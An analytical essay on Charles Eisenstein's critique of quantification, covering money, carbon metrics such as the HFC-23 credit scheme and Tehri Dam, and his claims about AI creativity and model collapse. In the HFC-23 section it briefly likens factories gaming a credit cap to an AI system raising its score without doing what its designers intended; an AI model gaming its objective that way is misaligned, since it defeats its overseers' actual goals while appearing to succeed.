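# Charles Eisenstein's critique of measurement and optimization, and what it implies for AI

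## What does Eisenstein say is lost when value becomes a number?

Charles Eisenstein is an American essayist and speaker who argues that modern societies mistake what they can count for what is real and valuable. He earned a degree in mathematics and philosophy at Yale in 1989, then spent ten years as a Chinese-English translator, according to the biography that the bookseller Abbey's prints with *Sacred Economics*. *The Ascent of Humanity*, which the author note *Charles Eisenstein* dates to 2007, covers civilization as a whole. *Sacred Economics* (2011) covers money, *The More Beautiful World Our Hearts Know Is Possible* (2013) covers personal and social change, and *Climate: A New Story* (2018) covers ecology. Since 2023 he has applied the same argument to artificial intelligence. He works through the argument step by step using the example of money.

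A metric is a number people use to judge how well something is going. A proxy is a metric that stands in for something harder to measure, as test scores stand in for learning. Optimization means searching for the action that makes a chosen number as high or as low as possible. For example, owners judge a firm by its profit, some take profit as a proxy for the good the firm does its customers, and managers look for decisions that raise profit. In the chapters on money, Eisenstein prefers to write of abstraction, homogeneity and the "unquantifiable".

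### From the Greek coin to the universal aim

In "Money and the Mind", the third chapter of *Sacred Economics*, Eisenstein sets aside economists' usual definition of money as a medium of exchange, unit of account and store of value, and begins with the earliest coins. These came from Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, and were made of a gold-silver alloy whose mix varied widely. Greek cities later accepted coins at more than the worth of their silver, and Sparta and some others struck them from base metals such as iron or lead. The stamp can therefore hardly have been a guarantee of the metal, which is what Aristotle took it for. Eisenstein takes his explanation from the classicist Richard Seaford, whose *Money and the Early Greek Mind* (2004) treats the stamp as a sign. On this view, a coin is worth a drachma because everyone in the city agrees to treat it as one, and from then on value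 is separate from the object that carries it.

Seaford lists the features of coined money, and Eisenstein connects them so that each more or less leads to the next. Money is homogeneous, since every one-drachma coin equals every other, however worn. In older Greek stories power lay in unique things, such as a scepter handed down from Zeus, whereas with coins only the number matters. Because money converts into nearly everything else, people begin to see other things as interchangeable units too, alike so long as they meet a specification. Eisenstein finds something disappointing in the phrase "You can always buy another one" for this reason.

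Eisenstein says money is impersonal because every dollar is the same and, unlike a gift, keeps no trace of its giver. If he has $2,000 in the bank, half from a friend and half from an enemy, he cannot choose to spend the enemy's thousand first and save the friend's. The people in a sale become alike too, each wanting the best deal. He thinks money causes this likeness, because different people want different things without a standard of value, but all want money once it can buy anything. Economists reverse the causation, assuming that people are by nature alike in maximizing self-interest and explaining money from there.

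Money is a universal means because people will take it in exchange for anything. Eisenstein has often watched plans for a new community collapse when someone asked where the money would come from. A universal means easily becomes a universal aim, because whatever a person wants, money looks like the way to get it. When his teenage son shows him the computer games he makes, Eisenstein catches himself wondering how to sell them and which programming skills would be more marketable.

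An aim of this kind has no natural stopping point, so the desire for money is unlimited. Aristophanes observed that people get enough of bread and sex but never of money. Eisenstein gives two explanations, which differ more than he suggests. One is that people use money to fill needs it cannot fill, so, as with a drug, they take more and more while the need remains. The other, which goes back to Aristotle, is that someone who wants money only to buy goods will want no more of it than of the goods, while someone who wants it as a store of wealth has no such limit. Redesigning money might reduce hoarding, and Eisenstein means to explore separating the medium of exchange from the store of value, but it is harder to see how a new currency would help people who shop because they are lonely.

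He then asks whether a life has any single aim, money or otherwise. He finds this "not at all obvious" and suspects that philosophers got the idea from money. Plato's Socrates, for example, calls intelligence the one right currency for which to exchange pleasures and pains. Eisenstein sees salvation and enlightenment in the same way, as single goals from which all other good things should flow. He thinks such a goal is a "spurious substitute" for the many different things people really want. This argument is incomplete, because an idea can be sound wherever it came from, and Eisenstein does not address what a utilitarian would answer, that friendship, food and music all matter for the same reason, which is that they make lives go better.

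The history behind the suspicion is also shaky. Seaford argues more broadly that the first Greek philosophers came to believe one substance underlies all visible things by unconsciously projecting monetary value onto the cosmos. The reviewer of *Money and the Early Greek Mind* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* admired the book's learning and care but objected that Seaford never explains how this projection works. The same reviewer doubted that people needed coins to learn the difference between a sign and the thing it marks, since Odysseus' scar is already such a sign in Homer. Seaford later added a comparison with India, where coinage and a philosophy of oneness also appeared at around the same time. The reviewer of *The origins of philosophy in ancient Greece and India* (2021) for *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* found the result intriguingly plausible and "very hard to assess", partly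 because Seaford narrows philosophy to the doctrine that everything is one and pays little attention to the practice of exchanging reasons. China gets two paragraphs in that book, though in *What the ancient Greek anxiety about money has to tell us* Seaford names it as the one conceivable exception to his claim that Greek society was the first to be pervaded by money. Eisenstein himself mentions China, noting that Lao Tzu lived at roughly the time of the first Chinese coins.

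Eisenstein's argument assumes less than Seaford's. The features on the list come from what Greek writers of the fifth century BCE said about money, and their accuracy doesn't depend on whether coins gave rise to philosophy. Eisenstein's suggestion that money taught people to look for a universal aim is a separate claim about how money influenced thought, and he qualifies it with "perhaps."

### What payment cannot guarantee

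In chapter 22 of the book, "Community and the Unquantifiable", Eisenstein argues that money cannot buy community, which grows out of people meeting one another's needs. Someone who pays for everything leaves the neighbors nothing to give. A present that is sold in shops either saves the recipient its price, which amounts to giving money, or is something the recipient did not need enough to buy. He says this is why poor people have much stronger communities than rich people. He offers no data for this, but draws on his own bankruptcy, when he lost his apartment and slept with his children in other people's living rooms.

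Eisenstein argues that money by itself can meet only needs that are the same for everyone, such as the need for calories, protein or vitamin C. Money can also buy a meal, a house or a song, but it cannot ensure that the cook cares, that the house is an extension of the person who lives in it, or that the singer is singing to this listener. A purchase can still include such qualities. When something unquantifiable "rides the vehicle" of the purchase, the buyer receives a gift on top of the goods. He calls the need that money alone cannot meet a need for the sacred, by which he means the experience of uniqueness and connectedness.

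The concert example gives good support to the idea that a buyer cannot write sincerity into a contract. It gives much weaker support to the separate idea that sincerity cannot be measured, since listeners do tell a committed performance from a routine one and could presumably give it a score, however crude.

Eisenstein's remedies are more moderate than his diagnosis might suggest. In *Sacred Economics* he says he will not advocate abolishing money. He credits it with helping to coordinate the labor of millions of people, most of them strangers to one another, and with fostering standardized things like machine parts and microchips. He suggests confining it to what is or should be standard. He once thought that restoring community would mean giving up industrial production, but by chapter 22 he considers this silly. He calls it "a delusion" to spend two days with a two-person handsaw on boards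 that a table saw would cut in an hour, just to become more interdependent. He wants people to keep using tools like the table saw and to meet the needs that now go unmet.

### Four claims that can fail separately

Eisenstein makes several claims in these chapters without separating or naming them, so the labels here are an outside reader's. The omission claim is that every measure leaves something out, and that interests and biases shape what is left out. In the money chapters, he argues for the first half of this claim but does not spell out the second. The interchangeability claim is that a common unit makes unlike things look replaceable by one another. The displacement claim is that pursuing a number damages what the number does not count. His examples are a chef who takes extra care and an engineer who builds a product better than it has to be. Neither profits from the extra effort,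 so competition eliminates it. The irreducibility claim is that part of reality is qualitative, so no amount of measurement can capture it.

Someone could accept the omission claim but reject irreducibility, arguing that a better measure would capture what the old one missed. Someone who thinks everything is measurable in principle could still worry about displacement, because nobody measures everything in practice.

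### The friend's thousand and the enemy's

Research on situations much like Eisenstein's bank account example shows that people don't treat money as interchangeable, even though he is right that the bank holds one balance. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who has studied this for decades, finds that people "earmark" money by where it came from and whom it is for. In *A Dollar Is a Dollar Is Not a Dollar*, Zelizer (2017) describes middle-class widows at the turn of the twentieth century who often rejected life insurance as blood money, and a family that put its compensation for a firefighter's death on 9/11 into a college scholarship fund. Low-income parents in the United States spend their tax refunds differently from wages or welfare. Zelizer called such cases "special monies" in the subtitle of a 1989 article, but *Twenty Years After The Social Meaning of Money* explains that she came to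 regret the phrase because it led readers to suppose that ordinary market money is free of such distinctions, as economists say.

Most of her subjects could keep their sums apart, but Eisenstein's two thousands are already together. Xindi He and Ning Zhu studied that situation in brokerage records, as the Scheller College of Business reports in *Why Where the Money Comes From Matters*. When the cash in an account had recently arrived from savings, investors bought less volatile stocks and held them longer. When it came from selling other stocks, they took more risk and the stocks they bought went on to do worse, even though the dollars were identical and in the same account. The labels were real, but their effect faded when the account was inactive for a while.

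Feelings about the source of money matter too. In *Emotional Accounting* (2009), Levav and McGraw had 648 students imagine a windfall received under happy or unhappy circumstances, for example from a rich brother or from one who was short of money himself. When offered a treat such as designer sunglasses, 44 percent of the students with the unhappy windfall declined to buy, compared with 27 percent of the others. In further experiments, some with real money, people preferred to spend unhappy windfalls on something useful or virtuous. *I will risk a stranger's money, but not my own* (2015) found that people gambled more readily with the money of someone distant than with that of someone close. This resembles the case of the enemy and the friend, except that the money in the study still belonged to the other person. On this evidence, Eisenstein probably would treat his two thousands differently,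 at least for a time.

Eisenstein could answer that the distinctions are in people's heads and habits, and that the shopkeeper who takes the enemy's dollar knows nothing of them. Earmarking might even count as evidence for his view, since people would hardly go to such trouble if money did not blur the differences they care about. *When tainted money should fund public goods* also notes that people can overcome their aversion to money with a bad history when the offer is large enough. Earmarks may also change less than they seem to. Morduch (2015), in *Economics and the Social Meaning of Money*, draws on a project that tracked the finances of 235 American households for a year. One couple kept the husband's earnings from fixing motorcycles in a separate pile for "fun stuff". Morduch, an economist who is largely sympathetic to Zelizer, allows that they might have spent about as much on fun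 had they pooled everything. That answer works for the motorcycle money but not for He and Zhu's investors, whose choice of stocks did change.

The data bear on a disagreement about whether money conflicts with close relationships. Zelizer rejects the belief that it does, which she calls the "hostile worlds" view, and argues that money is a product of social relations and takes its character from them. Eisenstein takes the hostile worlds view in chapter 3, where he writes of an "essential conflict" between money and personal relationship. In chapter 22 he is much closer to Zelizer, since he allows that a paid concert can carry a gift, and the evidence on earmarking favors this second position. The anthropologist Florence Weber, writing in the same collection of essays, gives his chapter 3 position some support. She shares Zelizer's approach but argues that people are protected from exploitation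 and abuse by boundaries between settings where they calculate and settings where they do not.

These studies count against the idea that people see all dollars as interchangeable. They don't test Eisenstein's larger worry, which is that people come to see everything dollars can buy, including land, food and neighbors, as interchangeable too. An investor who distinguishes two kinds of cash may still regard one forest as a fair replacement for another.

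### Hayek's case for leaving things out

The economist Friedrich Hayek's work provides a different kind of objection to the omission claim, because he argues that a price is useful for how little it contains. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) considers what happens when tin becomes scarce, whether because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for the metal. Users of tin see a higher price and use less, makers of substitutes see more demand, and their suppliers adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction, although hardly any of them know the cause. Nobody could have collected all the relevant facts in one place, but the price summarizes them, and an omission that Eisenstein would count as a loss makes coordination possible.

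Hayek also thinks that a common unit is unavoidable. Even a single mind that knew everything about a small economy would have to give each scarce resource a number to compare its uses, or else solve the whole problem again after every small change. This is an argument against abandoning such units, but Eisenstein does not want to abandon them. It also does not commit Hayek to a universal aim, because the numbers rank means, and he leaves the ends to individuals, who alone know how much each end matters to them.

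Hayek agrees with Eisenstein more than one would expect about what numbers leave out. He argues that knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" cannot enter into statistics, because statisticians must lump together things that differ in location and quality, sometimes in ways that matter for the decision at hand. He uses this argument against central planners, yet he praises prices, which are also numbers. The difference lies in who acts on them. A manager who reads the price of tin can fill in much of what it omits because she knows her own factory, while a planner with a table of national totals has no such knowledge to draw on. Eisenstein does not draw this distinction in the two chapters. It would improve his argument, since it suggests that a crude number does less harm when the people using it know what it leaves out.

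Eisenstein's best answer to Hayek concerns knowledge that never reaches the price because nobody who has it is buying or selling. The price of tin rises when a mine closes, but not when a working mine fouls a river, unless someone can charge for the river. In *Sacred Economics*, Eisenstein makes this kind of complaint about hidden subsidies for energy-intensive production and transport. Many economists would agree, and would add the missing cost to the price, as a carbon tax does. That would be a reasonable solution if omission were the only problem.

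Eisenstein's reason for doubting the cure must be that some value cannot be reduced to a number, and here he differs from Hayek. Hayek's shipper, who earns a living by filling half-empty steamers, relies on facts that can be counted but are scattered and out of date within a week. Eisenstein says that what the price misses has no amount at all. Neither Hayek's argument nor the examples of the song and the home-cooked meal settle whether he is right.

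## What happens, on his account, when climate policy follows a carbon count?

In *Climate: A New Story*, Eisenstein says about carbon much of what he had earlier said about money. He uses the term "carbon reductionism" for judging ecological health and policy by greenhouse gas totals alone. People who set out to protect rivers, soil and villages end up defending each by the tonnes of carbon it saves. *The Perverse Consequences of Carbon Reductionism*, part of the book's second chapter, argues that the resulting policies work against their own aims.

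The habit depends on the CO2-equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect over a set period, usually a hundred years. Eisenstein draws here on Camila Moreno and colleagues, critics of what they call carbon metrics. Moreno, Fuhr and Speich Chassé, in *Why cutting emissions alone won't solve climate change*, compare such abstractions to a car's high beams, which make whatever is outside them harder to see. Methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide differ in strength, in how long they last and in where they appear. With one unit, governments could set a single target, enter paddy fields, cows, forests and factories in the same account, and pay for cuts abroad instead of making them at home.

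### The dam at Tehri

Eisenstein's main example is the Tehri Dam on the Bhagirathi River in northern India, which opened in 2006 after decades of opposition. By his account, it flooded pristine ecosystems and ancient farms and displaced a hundred thousand villagers. Its promoters counted the greenhouse gas emissions it would prevent. He allows that the villagers' lives may have improved as measured by the floor space, plumbing and wiring in their new apartments. These measures left out the villagers' traditions, social ties and local knowledge, and the uniqueness of each place now under water.

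Some of the omitted harms could have been measured by testing water or counting animals. In the World Bank's *Request for Inspection*, residents complained that reservoir water was unfit to drink and that bears, pigs and tigers had come into populated areas after losing their habitat. It is much harder to see what measurement would have registered the loss of a river that people hold sacred.

Eisenstein also doubts that the dam reduced emissions. The villagers had used almost no fossil fuel, but then had to become urban consumers. Drowned vegetation gives off methane, and the drowned land no longer stores carbon as it did. The dam also holds back sediment that would have built up carbon-storing wetlands downstream. Finally, he says the dam did not replace any coal plants.

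Rough arithmetic suggests that his argument depends almost entirely on the last of these reasons. Power Technology's *Tehri Dam & Hydro Power Plant* puts the output at 3,568 gigawatt-hours, presumably per year. Generating that much from coal would release around 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Researchers who measured the reservoir's emissions in 2011 and 2012 found about 35 milligrams of methane and 440 of carbon dioxide per square meter per day. Over some 50 square kilometers of water, that makes less than 30,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, though reservoirs usually emit more in their first years. If every displaced villager took on India's average emissions of about two tonnes a year, that would add 200,000 tonnes. This leaves out the cement, the lost forest and the wetlands, but their effects would have to be very large to close the gap. The dam therefore almost certainly cut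 emissions if it replaced coal, but not if it only added to the supply.

His global figure for reservoirs looks too high as well. He cites 104 million tonnes of methane a year, or roughly 2.9 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Other published estimates range from about 100 million to 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, depending partly on which reservoirs the researchers include.

Tehri is also an awkward example because construction began in 1978, well before any climate treaty, so a carbon count cannot have been why India started building. Eisenstein writes that the dam generated carbon credits but cites no source. A much smaller project nearby fits his argument better. *The Bhilangana Dam on troubled waters* (Gilbertson, 2009) describes a 22.5-megawatt plant on a tributary of the Bhagirathi that won UN approval to earn credits in 2007, despite local protest. *Failed Mechanism* (Haya,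 2007) gives some general support to Eisenstein's doubt about dams and coal. It reports that few if any of the hydropower projects seeking credits at the time needed them to go ahead, and that more than a third of the approved projects were already complete when they were approved.

He sees the same pattern in biofuels. European companies acquired large tracts of land in Ghana to grow jatropha, a shrub with oil-rich seeds, on plantations of a thousand hectares or more. Much of the land was communal, so the companies dealt with chiefs who sometimes could not read what they were signing, and farmers arrived at their fields to learn that they were trespassing. He says that whether the fuel even lowers emissions depends on whether the count includes the cleared vegetation, the eroded soil and the farmers' new lives in the city. He objects to the industrial scale and the failure to consider local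 damage, not to biofuels themselves.

### What is a sea otter worth in carbon?

In *The Cult of Quantity*, from chapter 5, Eisenstein gives two reasons why counting more things would not solve the problem. One concerns how the parts of an ecosystem relate to each other. In arithmetic, factors are numbers multiplied to get a product, and changing one changes the product predictably. He thinks people who speak of the "factors" in climate change assume that nature can be separated into parts in the same way.

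Sea otters store almost no carbon, but they eat sea urchins. Without predators, urchins destroy kelp forests, which absorb carbon. An otter's contribution therefore depends on the urchins and kelp around it, and, according to a hypothesis Eisenstein reports, on whales too. After the Second World War, the hypothesis goes, whalers killed so many whales that orcas lost their main food and turned to seals, sea lions and otters. The urchins then multiplied and the kelp disappeared. Whales also carry nutrients up from deep water and release them near the surface, where they feed plankton. Eisenstein suggests this may explain why krill declined in Antarctic waters after the whales that ate them had gone, when one would expect krill to increase.

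These examples are strong evidence against giving each species a fixed carbon value, which trading otters against mangroves would require. But they don't establish his claim that quantitative models cannot encompass the biosphere, because an effect that depends on its surroundings can still be estimated. Ecologists can estimate how much otters help kelp on a particular coast, and Eisenstein relies on a study's estimate that whales' capacity to spread nutrients has fallen by 98 percent in the Southern Ocean and 86 percent in the North Atlantic.

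His other reason is that a carbon count leaves out what scientists don't yet know, and some people benefit from the gaps. Scientists began to appreciate the role of soil fungi in storing carbon only in the 1990s, and confirmed only in 2009 that fish excrete calcium carbonate, which helps buffer the sea against acidity. The study of whales and other large animals as carriers of nutrients dates from 2016. A count made a decade before each discovery would have given the process a value of zero. In some climate models, northern forests warmed the planet more than they cooled it, and he asks the reader to imagine a timber executive, perhaps a conscientious one, finding that result. He expects developers and polluters to use whichever errors suit them to make arguments that look scientific.

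The history does show that any carbon account is incomplete when someone draws it up. It gives less support to the irreducibility claim, that part of reality lies beyond all measurement, because scientists went on to measure every item on his list. It also suggests a more modest remedy than the one he wants: a regulator could record an unknown process as "unknown" instead of zero, and refuse to let anyone trade the forest away until someone finds out. That would not entirely satisfy Eisenstein. He imagines campaigners who oppose a strip mine on carbon grounds, and a company that responds by offering to run its bulldozers on biofuel and plant two trees for each one it fells. The campaigners, who opposed the mine because they love the mountain, are now stuck arguing about carbon figures.

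Eisenstein uses carbon figures himself to show that caring for local ecosystems makes sense even by the standard he rejects. In *The Emissions Obsession*, he admits to having "dabbled in a dangerous reductionism" by doing so, since it implies that a wetland matters for the carbon it holds. In the same passage, he recalls asking Oswald Schmitz, a researcher at Yale, why there was so little hard data on how ecosystems take up carbon. Schmitz answered that carbon above ground is much easier to measure than carbon in soil. Most soil surveys stop at a depth of 30 centimeters or a meter, though some grasses store carbon far deeper. Policy then drifts toward whatever is easy to measure, even when everyone involved is honest.

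### Paid to destroy waste gas

The displacement claim is that pursuing a number damages what the number does not count. The Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, is a better-documented case than Tehri. It let projects in developing countries earn a credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent they kept out of the air and sell it to polluters in rich countries, who could then emit a tonne more. Some of the most profitable projects burned HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas with little use that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

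*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits. Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* reports that even after the price fell to 11.75 euros a credit, destroying a tonne brought in about 137,000 euros. The equipment cost around $13.6 million to install and roughly $35,000 a year to run. A factory whose waste HFC-23 equalled 3 percent of its refrigerant output earned 351 credits for every tonne of refrigerant it made. Even at $10 each, those credits were worth about $3,500, more than the refrigerant itself, which sold in China for as little as 8,000 yuan (some $1,200) a tonne in 2008.

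The regulators had foreseen part of the problem, so they barred new factories from the scheme and limited how much refrigerant each existing one could claim for. They also capped the waste ratio that earned credits at the lower of 3 percent and the factory's own past minimum. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories under these rules produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could claim no credits for it, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made.

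*Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request for tighter rules from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, gives the details, drawing on 163 monitoring reports. Before the scheme, waste ratios varied a good deal from year to year. Afterwards, most factories kept theirs at the cap or just above it. When a factory in Mexico and another in China each went through a period without credits, their ratios dropped well below the cap, in one case to 1.1 percent. Another factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

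So the factories adjusted to the number, much as an AI system can raise its score without doing what its designers wanted. But the number mainly failed to count how much waste gas a factory would have made without the payment, which nobody can observe directly, rather than a river or a way of life. Making extra gas in order to burn it does not by itself warm the planet; the harm comes when a polluter elsewhere uses the credit to emit more. The refrigerant fits Eisenstein's claim more closely because it damages the ozone layer, which the carbon count left out altogether. Governments were phasing it out under another treaty, and Carbon Market Watch warned that credits could keep factories producing it after demand fell. The group presented this as a risk and had not shown that it had happened.

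The CO2-equivalent measure contributed to this, which supports the claim about interchangeability. Because the scheme treated the gases as interchangeable, it paid for destroying HFC-23 at the price of cutting an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, which was many times what destroying the HFC-23 cost. Critics proposed paying directly for the equipment instead, which would have kept the measurement and removed most of the temptation to produce more of the gas.

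The damage the scheme did is less clear than the factories' behavior. The caps took no account of growth in production that would have happened anyway, so some real cuts earned no credits. Munnings and colleagues estimate that these cuts nearly cancel out the excess credits, leaving little effect on net emissions. Their estimate depends on projections of what the factories would have done without the scheme. The European Union was unwilling to rely on such a balance and banned the credits from its carbon market after April 2013.

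### How many credits were real?

In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst, Toetzke and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had earned almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all carbon credits. They estimate that less than 16 percent of these credits stood for real emission reductions. The share was 11 percent for efficient cookstoves and 25 percent for avoided deforestation. Wind power in China and forest management in the United States showed no statistically significant reduction. The share was highest, at 68 percent, for projects that cut HFC-23 emissions, though that estimate rests on only a few plants.

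The scheme's most notorious projects did better than its wind farms. Without credits, the factories had no business reason to burn their waste gas, so most of what they destroyed was a real gain even if they inflated the total. Developers would probably have built the wind farms anyway. Most of the worthless credits in the sample came from generous assumptions and from payments for things that were going to happen regardless. These are failures of the count, but they matter for Eisenstein's argument because a count can fail in this way without anyone damaging something outside it. The overall evidence does support his distrust. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, review the wider literature and report that the most widely used programs often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more.

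### Why a tonne of carbon is not like a drachma

The comparison between carbon and money is weakened by the fact that a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet whatever anyone agrees, while a drachma's worth depends on the city's agreement. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) found that warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The gas also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a cement works causes the same warming as a tonne from a burned forest, even though the forest and the cement works are not themselves interchangeable. This defense is weaker for the CO2-equivalent, because methane largely disappears within a couple of decades and no single conversion rate can capture that difference.

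Measurement also exposed the failures. Schneider could show what the factories were doing because the scheme required them to file monitoring reports. Researchers at the German biodiversity center iDiv and their colleagues compared forests that earned credits with similar forests that did not, and found significantly less clearing than expected in 21 of 66 project areas and more in 11. Eisenstein could fairly reply that these audits checked only tonnes or hectares, and that nobody was auditing the villagers' lost traditions, but without the audits the worthless credits would have continued to look sound.

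Eisenstein asks for a shift in priorities toward healing ecosystems. He does not say that emissions are harmless, but he goes further than climate science allows. He calls the loss of forests, soil, wetlands and marine life a bigger threat to life on earth than fossil fuel emissions. The evidence supports this well for species extinctions so far, and in 2019 the UN's biodiversity panel also ranked changes in land and sea use above climate change as a cause of decline. But the claim does not hold for the climate, because fossil fuels account for around nine tenths of the carbon dioxide that people now emit. He also says that unless ecosystems recover, instability will keep growing even if fossil fuel use falls to zero, and that the result might be warming, cooling or wilder swings. The IPCC expects warming roughly to stop once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. Reaching net zero requires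 ending emissions from deforestation, so he is right that protecting forests is urgent, but the direction of change is not in doubt.

Moreno and her co-authors differ from him here. They object to carbon metrics largely because net accounting lets governments put off limiting fossil fuels, and the first remedy they list is to leave those fuels in the ground. Eisenstein expects that if people protect ecosystems and reconnect human life with the rest of nature, "emissions will surely fall as well", even without a campaign against them. He doesn't explain how this would happen, and a government could protect every mangrove on its coast while its power stations kept burning coal.

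## What does Eisenstein himself say about AI?

Some years before he wrote about AI, Eisenstein described the ambition he now sees behind it. In *Why We Think Only the Measurable is Real*, an extract from a conference talk that his website posted in April 2019, he says that people committed to numbers respond to every failure of measurement by measuring more. For example, if their carbon accounts were wrong because they left out whales, they will add whales. He says their utopia would be "one big dataset" that let them administer the world rationally, "through the precise application of force".

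Eisenstein is also blunter here than in the climate book about who benefits from gaps in measurement. He says the things people choose not to measure are usually those that would disturb the institutions already in power. His example is gross domestic product, which rises when families start paying for the childcare, cooking and music that people once provided for one another. A country can therefore record the loss of much of its community life as economic growth.

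He sorted the omissions more carefully in an episode of Nate Hagens's podcast *The Great Simplification* recorded in August 2026 (Hagens and Eisenstein, 2026). Some things are hard to measure, some would embarrass whoever pays for the measuring, some nobody thinks to measure, and some are entirely qualitative. A big enough dataset could include everything except the last group, so his case against the dream rests on the irreducibility claim. He told Hagens that there were no fireflies that summer where he lives in Rhode Island, and that their absence had no measurable effect on him but left him feeling much poorer. People can count fireflies, though, and Hagens replied that Minnesota had had a banner year. A researcher could even ask Eisenstein to rate his loss out of ten. He would presumably say that the rating is not the loss, but people find thermometer readings useful even though a reading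 is not heat.

### Quantity and quality

Eisenstein's first long statement on AI is his part in *On the cusp*, a written conversation from spring 2023 with Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher who wants governments to regulate AI, and Freely, a healer and artist who is more hopeful. He joins about halfway through. He says AI converts one set of data into another, so it suits problems and needs that people can quantify. Developers may try to make up for what the data omits by collecting more, but he argues that "no amount of quantity adds up to quality." He worries most that technology may meet the quantifiable needs so well that people forget the others and chase more and more of what they don't much need. He also expects policing, credit and government to neglect what can't be quantified as calculation replaces human judgment.

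In this conversation, Eisenstein credits AI with finding patterns beyond human comprehension, and mentions protein folding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers Chinese messages by following rules, without knowing any Chinese, and concluded that a computer running a program would not understand Chinese either. Eisenstein calls this argument unsound because the whole room might understand even if the man does not. But he says that AI in its current form cannot do most of the important tasks well, because intelligence is more than computation.

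The line about quantity and quality could mean that a description in numbers is never the thing itself, just as a sound file is not a singer. It could also mean that a machine working on numbers cannot do work that takes imagination or judgment. Someone can accept the first claim and still expect the machine to write good songs. In 2023 Eisenstein did not separate the two claims. He has since conceded a good deal about what machines can do, but he still holds the first claim.

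### Do language models only reshuffle?

A large language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and usually also to follow instructions and complete tasks. In *From Homogeneity and Bedlam to Sense and Sensibility*, from about August 2023, Eisenstein writes that such models "reshuffle the bits". He accepts that they do this better than people, but says a true creator adds something that was not there before. He believes people get this new material from outside the world of symbols, through the senses, the body and spirit. He says he could not have written the essay without "input from the ocean" that day.

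This no longer holds as a limit on what AI can produce. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

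Eisenstein could reply that a proof still only rearranges existing symbols, but the same is true of human mathematicians' proofs, so this wouldn't distinguish people from machines. He could more plausibly reply that mathematics is symbolic work, at which he had always expected computers to excel. But his essay made a general claim about where novelty comes from, and this novel proof came from a system with no direct experience of the physical world.

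Poetry ought to be a better example for Eisenstein, who wrote in the same essay that nobody would call AI poetry inspired. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ten well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations. The participants were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group rated the imitations higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, though people gave poems lower ratings when told that a machine had written them. The participants were not expert readers, and many may have preferred the imitations because they were easier to follow. That would be consistent with Eisenstein's complaint about triteness, but not with his confidence that people notice it.

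His claim about sameness has stronger support. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers of very short stories access to AI-generated ideas. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative than those of writers who worked alone, but the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

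### Tasks that a machine can check

Eisenstein's narrower distinction is between what can be computed and what cannot. Computer scientists call a problem uncomputable if no program can solve every case of it, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such problems exist. Eisenstein means, more loosely, anything that nobody can turn into a "representational model".

Recent evidence shows a divide of roughly this kind. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if someone can reliably check the result, as Lean checks a proof or tests check a program. Open-ended tasks include choosing which problem deserves ten years of work and deciding what a town should do with its riverbank. People may disagree about what counts as a good answer to such questions.

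Eisenstein's divide is not the same as the one Kapoor and his colleagues describe, however. A legal strategy or a town plan is easy to put into words and figures, so by Eisenstein's test AI should handle it well, but it is hard to verify. The gap Kapoor and his colleagues describe concerns feedback, and it could narrow if people found better ways to judge open-ended work. Eisenstein considers his limit permanent because he thinks it lies in the nature of reality. The evidence supports him to the extent that AI has advanced fastest where a clear score is available. It gives no reason to think that the slower tasks are out of reach, and Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

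### Models that feed on their own output

Eisenstein's essay about reshuffling grew out of an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues (2023). In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, they trained each new generation of image generators on the output of the previous one. They called the result "model autophagy disorder", after mad cow disease. In the pictures that Eisenstein reproduces, a faint cross-hatching spreads over the faces from one generation to the next. When the researchers kept only the better-looking images for training, quality held up longer but the faces became more alike. The words "homogeneity" and "bedlam" in Eisenstein's title refer to these results.

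To see why variety shrinks, suppose a model learns the spread of people's heights from 100 measurements, generates 100 new heights, and passes them to the next model, which does the same. Very tall and very short people are rare, so a sample often misses them, and the next model has no data on them. If each model takes the variance of its sample as the true variance, the expected variance falls by 1 percent per generation, to about 37 percent of the original after 100 generations.

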